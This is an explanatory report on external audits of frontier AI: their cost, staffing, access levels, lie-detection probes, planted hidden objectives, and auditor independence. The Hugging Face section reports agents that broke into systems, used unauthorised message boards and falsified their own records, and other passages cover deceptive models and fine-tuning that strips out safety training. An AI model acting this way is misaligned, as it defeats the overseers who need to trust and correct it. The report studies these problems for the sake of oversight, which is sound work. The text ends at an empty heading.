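A leading developer with fixed costs of $20 billion a year spends $71 million in about 31 hours. The hypothetical $2.05 million audit would cost about 0.01% of that developer's annual fixed costs. Even for a follower like MiniMax, it would cost only about 1.5% of a year's spending on research compute.

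METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in the summer of 2026 that a lack of people was limiting METR more than a lack of money. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) reports her saying that METR, which then had about 35 employees, would ideally be many times larger and could raise the money it needed. Her statement is more credible because charities usually have a reason to say they need money.

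METR has still managed to grow, though more slowly than Barnes wanted. Its June progress report mentions strong interest from candidates and several new researchers from top PhD programmes. By October it had somewhat fewer than 50 full-time staff.

It is less clear how much of the shortage comes from developers' pay. Realtid's *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival* reports that Meta, OpenAI and xAI offer very high pay to experienced AI specialists. Some offers reportedly reached several billion kronor, or hundreds of millions of dollars, in cash and shares over several years. These companies also hired people from Thinking Machines Lab, a well-funded start-up that had lost 13 of its 42 original team members.

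Few people receive offers that large, so such offers are a poor measure of the usual pay gap between auditors and developers. The $330,000 a year that Cottier and colleagues used for GPT-4's contributors is within METR's advertised range, although it comes from an earlier labour market. METR's salaries are high by most standards, but as a nonprofit it can't offer shares. A proper comparison would use the total pay, including shares, that both kinds of employer offered the same people.

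### Whether money, staff or time is the tighter limit

Money still limits some auditors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem was "to a degree" money, because evaluators need a viable way to pay for their work. Founders Pledge, which made five grants in this area in the first half of 2026, reports that public bodies have the authority to test frontier models but lack the means to do it well. It thinks these bodies need outside expertise even for their basic duties. Others in the field may therefore not match METR's success in raising money.

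For audits of whole companies, staffing seems to be the tighter limit. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes an arrangement that occupies more than a tenth of METR's full-time staff. Placing six people at each of four developers would take 24 people, about half of METR's staff, and doing the same at twenty developers would take 120, more than twice its staff. The cost of building tests falls per developer as the number of developers grows, but the staff needed for each developer does not, so a shortage of auditors is easier to manage in a concentrated market.

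New staff would take time to train. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting graduate students and other academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills. Automation could reduce human work, although they think auditors might need to spend the savings on more compute as the risks grow.

Time is often the most immediate constraint on pre-release testing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then received only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluations, says at least 20 business days are often necessary. According to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

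A larger budget can't fully make up for a short audit period. An auditor can pay to run many attempts at once, but a test like Kirgis's, in which an agent works for six days, would take up all six calendar days SecureBio had, leaving no time to judge the results.

Extra testing time can also cost the developer much more than the audit itself. Extending the test from 4 business days to 20 delays a release by about three weeks. If rivals overtake the model six months after it is ready, the delay takes up about an eighth of its time at the frontier. For a model that would have earned $10 billion in those six months, the delay could cost up to $1.2 billion, although some customers would buy the company's older models in the meantime.

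Starting audits earlier would avoid much of that loss. Auditors with continuing access can examine versions of a model during training, and METR's periodic reviews don't have to wait for a release. But this work requires people at the company for months, which makes the shortage of qualified staff harder to solve.

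## Choosing which access, data and compute to request

An auditor with a small team and a few weeks can't use everything a developer might hand over. The practical approach is to work out what evidence would answer the audit's question and request the least access that provides it. Finding out whether a hiring tool favours men takes many queries and little else, while finding out whether a model conceals an ability may require access to its internals.

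In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide a request into access to the model, information about it, and time, and combine these into three levels. The levels are an attempt to define the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers to give outside evaluators.

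| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, reasoning traces, versions without safety training, filters switched on or off | System prompt, topics left out of training, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update |
| AL2 | Adds word probabilities and fine-tuning on the auditor's own data | Adds the methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | A large jump in capability |
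| AL3 | Adds full internals and custom training methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | A release that depends on the result |

SecureBio's four days of access to GPT-6 Astra fell well short of even AL1. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further) as grey-box access, but Casper and colleagues allow it only with white-box access or a remote equivalent.

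Deeper access sometimes saves time and money. Suppose a model picks the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question once in 1,000 tries. An auditor who sees only outputs needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. An auditor who also sees the model's word probabilities can read the 0.1% from a single query. The saving disappears for long tasks that can be completed in many ways, such as breaking into a computer network.

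### An experiment on three audit tasks

Goyal and colleagues measured how far access, data and compute can replace one another. They used a small neural network, which they call a probe, as the auditor. They trained the probe on examples with known answers and scored it on new ones, with 64 runs for every combination of access, number of queries and probe size.

| | Fairness gaps | Manipulated answers | Lies |
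|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe judges | The difference between a model's average predictions for two groups | Whether the developer swapped in the model's answer to another input | Whether a reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, hidden layers at six depths |
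| Number of queries | From 4 to 100 for each estimate | From 1 to 1,400 for each model | From 100 to 3,000 for each model |
| Probe size in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

The classifiers sort inputs into two classes using five numbers. Hidden layers are the intermediate calculations between a model's input and output. "24B" means 24 billion parameters.

In the fairness task, the probe estimated

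gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2|

Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Access matters so little here because the gap is a property of the model's outputs. If an auditor simply averages yes-or-no predictions for each group, with half the queries from each and about half the answers positive, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√n after n queries, or 0.1 with 100 queries and 0.01 with 10,000. An auditor checking for discrimination should therefore use its bargaining power to get a generous query limit.

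For the other two tasks, Goyal and colleagues used AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie (or manipulated answer) as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The dishonest developer made the manipulated answers hard to spot by swapping in the model's response to a similar input that fell in the opposite class and had a raw score of similar size. With predictions alone, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. The raw score added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers discard. Extra queries stopped helping much after about 100 per model.

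Those averages add up to only about 0.69, so an auditor with full access would still often be fooled. The experiment also assumed that the developer handed over the genuine internals of the swapped input. A developer who also forged the internals would be harder to catch, although Goyal and colleagues point out that forging many layers convincingly takes much more effort than changing one answer.

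In the lie-detection task, a language model had a system prompt with an instruction to deceive, and the probe was given the model's reply but not that instruction. The first hidden layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035 when trained on 3,000 transcripts.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
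|---|---|---|
| Without hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| With one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

(The 0.73 follows from the reported gain of about 0.17 between 100 and 3,000 transcripts.) For this task, an auditor should ask for one hidden layer and would gain little by insisting on the others.

Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. The probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral when it used only the reply text. Mistral was also the only model for which extra transcripts could make up for lack of access to the model's internals. An access requirement based on tests of one model could therefore be wrong for another.

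The probes also did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models lied by changing an answer under pressure, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. Extra transcripts usually lowered these scores slightly for probes that used hidden layers, perhaps because those probes were detecting traces of the instruction to lie. An auditor looking for unprompted deception therefore can't rely on a detector trained only on models that were told to lie.

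### Reading the level curves

Goyal and colleagues summarise their results with level curves, which work like the contour lines on a map. If P(access, queries, compute) is the best score a probe achieves with those resources, a level curve joins all the combinations for which

P(access, queries, compute) = a chosen score

Where a curve slopes, an auditor can accept less of one resource for more of the other and reach the same score, but where it runs parallel to one resource's axis, more of that resource doesn't raise the score.

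Suppose an auditor needs a score of 0.90 on the lies it has trained for. On average, it can reach that score with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, or with fewer than 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. A developer that refuses to reveal any internals could offer the 3,000 transcripts instead. That would not be enough if the auditor needs 0.95, because none of the output-only combinations in the experiment averaged more than 0.90. For manipulated answers, extra queries cannot make up for limited access when the auditor sees only predictions, since the score stays at 0.50 however many it makes.

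The curves are optimistic because each point is the best of 64 runs on the test data. A real auditor doesn't have the correct answers, so can't tell which run to trust. However, a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

Charnock and colleagues seem to contradict Goyal and colleagues when they write that aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". Their example is a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves), which is very hard to find from outputs even with the full training dataset. But they accept that richer information or deeper access can partly make up for a short audit. The two papers mostly agree that substitution works for some questions but not others.

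### Why the study doesn't price a frontier audit

Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers, and the third used open-weight models with transcripts from an existing benchmark. "Compute" in the study means the number of parameters in the auditor's probe, which never exceeded 200,000. It excludes the cost of running the audited model, which is usually larger. Epoch AI's repeated attempts at 68 mathematics problems cost over $220,000 in compute, and a bigger probe wouldn't have reduced that. The finding that extra compute rarely helps detect lies or manipulation therefore doesn't justify giving auditors a smaller budget for running tests.

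"Data" in the study means queries, and its highest level of access extends only to hidden layers, not to the training data that some audits need. Drawing the curves requires full access to the model and a set of known answers, so an auditor that has been refused access must use curves from other models and hope that they apply.

### When outputs are not enough

Testing a model's outputs can prove that a failure exists but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every input. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that flatters its users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor might compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, find no difference, and still have missed the questions where one appears. If the model's internals contain no trace of whether the user is conservative or liberal, the auditor has much stronger evidence that its answers don't depend on the user's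 politics.

Output-only access also prevents an auditor from testing a safety filter separately from the model behind it.

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model furthest towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training.

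An auditing game gives more direct evidence. According to Goyal and colleagues, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but the team with only API access did not. We can't tell from this comparison whether the weights or the data led to the success, and with so few teams, skill or luck could have contributed.

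A larger experiment gives less support for white-box access. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat access, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised that to 58.0% without using the model's internals. The tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

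White-box tools came second. On the models easiest to audit, the five tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. One tool, which altered the model's internals to make it more honest, lowered the success rate across all the models to 22.3%.

This is partly because the agent used its tools badly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence, but the agent ignored it, couldn't separate it from noise, or failed to turn it into a guess. A skilled human team might learn more from the same access to a model's internals. The gains from black-box tools were also small or absent on the models that were hardest to audit.

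*AuditBench* suggests two easy additions to any request: plain-text continuation and the ability to write the first words of the model's reply. Both go beyond a normal chat window without revealing anything about the model's internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and carries fewer risks than deeper access. An auditor could reasonably ask first for black-box access with these two features, and save white-box requests for questions that outputs can't settle.

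### Which questions need retraining

Most audit questions concern an existing model, which the developer has already paid to train, so the auditor pays only for inference and perhaps some fine-tuning. A few questions concern a model that doesn't exist, such as the one the developer would have made with different training data, and answering those directly requires training that model.

| Question | Main thing to request | New training |
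|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups differently? | A high query limit | None |
| Did the developer report the model's real answers? | Internals for the same inputs | None |
| What can the model do without its safeguards? | A version without safety training or filters | None |
| Could a thief or customer remove the safeguards? | Fine-tuning | A little |
| Did banned material get into the training data? | A way to search the data | None |
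| Did removing that material cause the model to lose a skill? | A matching model trained with the material | A full run, or several smaller ones |

The last row is the only one where high training costs directly block outsiders. OpenAI's final training run for GPT-4.5 would have cost about $390 million at rental prices, more than five times the $71 million that METR raised in six months. One extra run might not be enough, because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance. Comparing three models trained with the material and three without it would cost nearly $2 billion, even if the released model were one of the six.

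Smaller models make such comparisons affordable. Training cost is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so a model with one-thirtieth of each would cost about $430,000. Six of them would cost about $2.6 million, similar to the price of an audit. But a model that small may never acquire the skill in question, in which case removing the material would appear to make no difference.

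The cost of repeating training also depends on the stage. DeepSeek-V3's reported training cost included about $5.3 million for pre-training and only about $10,000 for post-training. An auditor with the pre-trained model and the post-training data could therefore repeat post-training cheaply. Developers that rely more heavily on reinforcement learning probably spend much more on post-training, so claims about this stage aren't always cheap to check.

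Auditors can often answer part of their question without retraining a model from scratch. Suppose a developer says it removed a dangerous biological skill by filtering its training data. The auditor can first test a version without safety training to see whether the skill is missing or the model is just refusing to use it. The auditor can then fine-tune the model on a small amount of biology. If the skill returns almost immediately, the filtering gives little protection against anyone who steals the model. The auditor can also search the training data for material that the filter missed.

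None of this proves that the filtering caused the model to lose the skill. To investigate the cause, the auditor could ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and for the small-scale experiments the developer ran before choosing the filter. If a skill appears between two checkpoints, the auditor knows roughly when the model learned it, but not from which data. The developer's experiments come closer to a real comparison, but the developer designed them and may have kept only the ones that worked.

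For most safety questions, an auditor that can't get an answer is short of access, time or staff. Giving it enough money to train a frontier model would not change that.

### Using open models as substitutes

An auditor can do almost anything to an open-weight model without permission, so these models are good for developing auditing methods. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in Llama by fine-tuning it on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or on 40,000 invented documents describing it. They had added the behaviours themselves, so they knew the right answer to every audit, which an auditor of a closed model does not.

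Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on an open model. An auditor can use the same method today with only API access to the closed model. If an attack succeeds, it is a finding about the closed model itself. The auditor learns little from a failed attack, because the two models may have different weaknesses.

Measurements transfer less well from open-weight models to closed ones. Lie detection from text varied from 0.78 to 0.91 among four open-weight models, so an auditor can't infer a closed model's score from theirs. Followers' models are also about six months behind the frontier. They can indicate what frontier models from six months earlier could do after fine-tuning, but when an ability first appears in a new frontier model, auditors have no open model with that ability to study. Open models also don't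 help auditors assess the closed developer's own filters, monitoring or staff procedures.

Answering questions about training data usually requires a fully open model, whose developer has released the data and training code as well as the parameters. An outsider can then inspect the exact training data, or change it and retrain the model, though the cost of retraining limits such experiments to fairly small models. These experiments can show that a type of filtering works in principle, but not whether a particular company applied it properly.

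The case for white-box access also relies largely on open models. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator appeared to have tried it on a closed model. They relied on public information, so they may have missed private trials.

### Why developers refuse, and which safeguards help

Developers mainly worry that an auditor could leak trade secrets or help someone copy the model. Even limited access carries this risk. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and parts of its design. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary API access to extract training data and to train rival models on the answers. Limiting auditors to an API therefore doesn't remove the risk, since every paying customer already has that access.

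A second worry is that an auditor working for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The risk grows as the number of developers falls, because if there are only four frontier developers, one auditor could see the secrets of all of them. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, because developers regularly hire each other's researchers.

Privacy law can restrict access to training data and user conversations. Brundage and colleagues add that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some information. Giving auditors access also takes up the developer's staff time. A company may have other motives for citing these reasons, such as avoiding bad findings, so it helps to ask which item creates the problem and whether a safeguard would solve it.

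The simplest safeguard against model copying is to keep the parameters on the developer's servers and let the auditor run white-box tests remotely. The auditor can write those tests on a mock version of the model before the developer runs them on the real one. Remote access needs careful design because some combinations of internal signals would let an auditor reconstruct the parameters. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which developers can object to specific requests and someone else decides whether to grant them.

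To protect trade secrets, auditors can work at the developer's offices on monitored computers, under confidentiality agreements. Nuclear inspection is a precedent. Over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries visit facilities for the International Atomic Energy Agency. Companies planning a merger use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. An auditor with several rival clients could assign a separate team to each, but would need more staff.

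An auditor can analyze private data without seeing the records. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 pilot in which outside researchers studied the effects of the video platform Dailymotion's algorithms using viewing data they never saw. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for this purpose, took part. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on AI evaluations that protect both developers' intellectual property and data owners' privacy.

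Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a chip, can protect the auditor's secrets as well. The developer supplies the model, the auditor supplies the questions, and neither sees the other's input. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The trial used an open-source model instead of Anthropic's own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a later evaluation with Google that used unpublished test questions from Singapore's AI safety institute and the benchmark organisation MLCommons.

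Enclaves suit tests that an auditor can write in advance. They are less useful when each question depends on the previous finding, as in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. For such work, auditors still need to be able to query the model freely, read internal records and talk to staff.

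## Checking an auditor's independence when clients are few

An auditor with good access and a capable team may still soften its report if the company it audits decides whether to give it more work. Accountants have studied this problem for decades, and some of their theory, evidence and rules apply to AI audits.

### What an auditor loses by reporting bad news

In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability that the auditor both finds a problem and reports it. Finding a problem depends on skill and access, and reporting it depends on independence.

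An auditor that already knows a client's systems can do the next audit more cheaply than a newcomer, so it can charge a little more than the work costs and still keep the client. Suppose an auditor earns $300,000 a year above its costs from each client and expects to keep each one for five years, making each client worth $1.5 million. If it finds a serious problem at one client, and reporting the problem carries a 50% chance of losing that client, the expected cost of reporting is $750,000.

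Staying silent is also risky. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the problem comes to light anyway, and that every client would then drop the auditor.

| Number of clients | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $750,000 | $600,000 |
| 7 | $750,000 | $1,050,000 |
| 20 | $750,000 | $3,000,000 |

In general, if p is the chance of losing the client after a bad report, d is the chance that a hidden problem comes to light, and N is the number of equal clients, reporting is cheaper when

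d × N > p

The auditor in the example needs more than five clients for honesty to be more profitable than dishonesty. The value of each client cancels out, so doubling every fee would not change this threshold. DeAngelo also concluded that an auditor with many clients has more to lose if someone exposes a dishonest report.

This reasoning assumes that other clients want an honest auditor. Listed companies do, because investors have to believe their accounts. A developer that buys a voluntary audit might prefer a lenient auditor, so a blunt report on one developer could put off the other three. The formula also leaves out fines, lawsuits and the auditor's conscience.

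Two people in the field have expressed the same worry to CNBC. Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, said that without government oversight, evaluators that rely on large developers for revenue could start "rubber-stamping".

### Evidence from financial auditing

Research on financial auditing is divided on whether such incentives bias findings in management's favour. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that it shows systematic bias. But Reynolds and Francis (2000) studied local offices of the five largest US accounting firms and found no sign that they went easier on their bigger clients. The offices were stricter with them, perhaps because a failed audit of a large company does more damage to the auditor.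 Chung and Kallapur (2003) found no significant link between a client's importance to its auditor and unusual accounting adjustments, which companies can use to make their profits look better.

Chen, Sun and Wu (2010) found that in China in the late 1990s, individual auditors were less likely to object to the accounts of clients who mattered more to them. The pattern disappeared after China strengthened investor protection around 2001.

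These studies suggest that a large client does the most harm when an auditor has little to fear from a bad audit. AI auditors seem to have less to fear than US accountants do. Most have no licence to lose, and investors don't yet rely on their reports as they rely on audited accounts. The US studies also covered firms that had thousands of clients and could survive losing any one of them.

But size doesn't always protect an auditor's independence. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. Enron disclosed total fees to Andersen of about $52 million for 2000. The fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue but mattered much more to its Houston office, which handled the account, so a limit on the whole firm's dependence on one client would not have caught the problem.

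### The 15% limit

Accountants have such a limit in the code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which many countries adopt or adapt. According to the text published by IFAC, the international accountants' federation, clients usually negotiate and pay audit fees themselves, which might threaten their auditors' independence. The code allows this but is stricter for "public interest entities", such as listed companies and banks. ICAEW's *Fees charged to audit clients* gives the threshold for these clients as 15% of the firm's total fees.

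An auditor can cross the 15% threshold without immediately losing the client. After two consecutive years above it, the firm has to consider having an outside accountant review its work before it issues an opinion. If the dependence lasts five years, the firm must step down after the fifth year's opinion. IRBA's *Summary of Prohibitions in the IESBA Code Applicable to Audits of PIEs* (2024), from South Africa's audit regulator, notes an exception for compelling reasons of public interest. The same rule changes also require firms to publicly disclose information about fees, according to IESBA's *Final Pronouncement*.

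If an AI auditor has N equal clients and gets a fraction x of its income from elsewhere, each client supplies

(1 − x)/N

An auditor with four equal clients and no other income gets 25% of its income from each. To reduce each client's share to 15%, it needs to earn 40% of its income elsewhere, because the four clients together can then supply only 60%. With no other income, it needs at least seven equal clients, because six would supply 16.7% each.

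At the hypothetical price of $2.05 million per audit, four clients pay a total of $8.2 million. The auditor would need an income of $13.7 million, including $5.5 million from donors, governments or other customers. When clients pay different amounts, the largest payment determines how much income the auditor needs. If one client paid $4 million of that $8.2 million, the auditor would need $18.5 million from other sources, or 69% of its income.

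Developers' 2026 accounts suggest that the market can support only two to five leaders, so an auditor is unlikely to find seven to audit. Followers could make up the number, but they would probably buy smaller audits. Competition between auditors makes the limit harder to meet. If two auditors each take two of four developers, each client supplies half of its auditor's fees, and the auditor needs 70% of its income from elsewhere to meet the limit.

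A large consulting firm can easily stay under the 15% limit. Accenture, whose specialist AI business Faculty is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so Anthropic could pay it $10 billion a year without reaching the limit. But Accenture also has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and NPR reports that the two companies didn't address the possible conflict in their press releases about the evaluation. Anthropic is paying for the evaluation directly. After Enron, it would make sense to calculate the share for Faculty as well as for Accenture, and to include the other business between Accenture and Anthropic.

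The 15% figure is a convention. In the earlier example, honesty becomes more profitable for the auditor than dishonesty when each client supplies less than 20% of its income. If the chance of exposure fell from 10% to 5%, that threshold would fall to 10%.

### Dependence without fees

METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It therefore earns no fees from developers, but it depends on them in other ways. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR said that working with unreleased models and receiving free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies."

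Free computing can easily be counted in the 15% test at its market price. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits during the six-day Hugging Face investigation, which is about 3% of the $13.6 million it received in contributions in 2024. A smaller auditor with $1.6 million in donations and the same credits would get 20% of its resources from one developer without charging a fee.

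Access to a developer's unreleased models is harder for an auditor to replace than money. An auditor that loses a paying client can look for another or ask a donor for help, and one with more work than staff may hardly notice the loss. But only the developer can provide access to its unreleased models. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If one of them stopped cooperating, METR would lose access to a fifth of the companies it has examined this way, and possibly to the one with the most capable models.

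Donor funding helps because donors pay an auditor to be credible and are likely to leave if they learn that it hid a problem. But it doesn't reduce the risk of reporting a problem, since the developer can still refuse the auditor access next time.

Public institutions face the same difficulty. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

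### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

Goyal and colleagues criticise the limits on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms each limit but adds details that make some look more reasonable.

| Limit | METR's account |
|---|---|
| Three researchers | Two came from METR. The third came from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and worked under contract to METR |
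| Six days at OpenAI's offices | They planned two days, and OpenAI invited them back for two further visits of two days each |
| Seven agreed questions | Six resembled questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh |
| No queries to the main model | OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either |
| OpenAI's right to redact | This covered all non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work |

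The extra visits made a large difference. The researchers began with about 80 transcripts of agents' activity and had about 285 by the second visit. OpenAI's own check suggested that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On 3 August the researchers had proposed a broader set of records but made the request optional, and OpenAI went ahead without them because collecting them would take substantial time. OpenAI later changed its mind and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had, raising coverage to slightly more than 90%. The researchers learned only then that agents had falsified parts of their own records.

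A report based only on the two planned days would have missed this. But OpenAI decided whether each extra visit took place, so the researchers had a reason to stay on good terms with it while they were still asking for data.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which matches the dates of nearly all the transcripts the researchers read. Agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and broke further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both events were out of scope.

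The final list also left out several questions about OpenAI itself, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether the company's safeguards worked and how well it had investigated the incident. OpenAI added the question of whether the benchmark the agents were attempting had contributed to their behaviour. This was a fair question, since many of the tasks were impossible. But under the final list, the researchers could examine a test designed by outside experts and could not examine OpenAI's training.

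OpenAI's staff had no access to the main model either, so the researchers' lack of access looks less like concealment. Without it, though, they couldn't rerun the agents to check an explanation. They also relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them. A rival's model would have avoided this conflict, but using one could have exposed OpenAI's secrets to a competitor.

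Between 1 and 21 August the researchers sent OpenAI six versions of their report. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Its general feedback also led the researchers to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the redactions noted in the text. The researchers did not see OpenAI's own report before publication.

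METR also disclosed that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. The concern affected its judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though it stands by its conclusions. This is direct evidence that dependence on access can influence a report even when the auditor charges no fee. It doesn't show which passages changed or that the findings became milder. An auditor that kept quiet about such a concern would look more independent than METR, so readers should be careful about counting the disclosure against METR.

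### Who decides what an auditor can publish

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

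Anthropic told Reuters that this description didn't fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, while it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text, but redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

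These statements leave the companies with considerable control. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, so what the evaluator can publish depends heavily on what counts as confidential. Some trade secrets are also evidence about risk. In the Hugging Face report, for example, OpenAI redacted some details of how the main model was trained and used. Readers would want those details to judge whether other models might behave the same way.

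Anthropic's approval right applies to new auditors, which have the most reason to please it because they hope to be invited back. Approval can also distort the public record even if no report is altered. Suppose auditors complete ten audits and find serious problems in three. If developers block two of those three reports, the public sees serious problems in one of eight audits, or 12.5% instead of 30%. If every audit were announced before it began, the public would at least know that two reports were missing.

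Reuters reports that one safeguard under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, to prevent leaks to rivals. If this applies to whole organisations and not just to individuals, each auditor could have only one developer as a client at a time, the arrangement that would make it most dependent on that client.

More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have broad access, protection from retaliation and independent control of their findings. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so.

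### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees willing to explain what happened. The Hugging Face investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact for that investigation, and Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the incident.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked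 intellectual property, which he denies.

The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and couldn't get the IT department to revoke it afterwards.

OpenAI gives a different account. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes a statement in which the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It told NPR that the researchers had broken its policies more than once and that their misconduct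 went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and the researchers have an interest in how people see their dismissal. METR, which might know what Korbak told it, declined to comment. It may have good legal reasons, but it also needs OpenAI's cooperation for future work.

Either account shows a weakness in the audit arrangements. If OpenAI is right, employees shared information outside its procedures, and future agreements should state in writing what staff may tell an auditor. If the researchers are right, a developer can weaken an audit by dismissing the people who talk to the auditor, without breaking its contract. Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak, according to CNBC. An auditor could agree on its contacts in advance and report any who leave or become unavailable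 during the work.

### A checklist for independence

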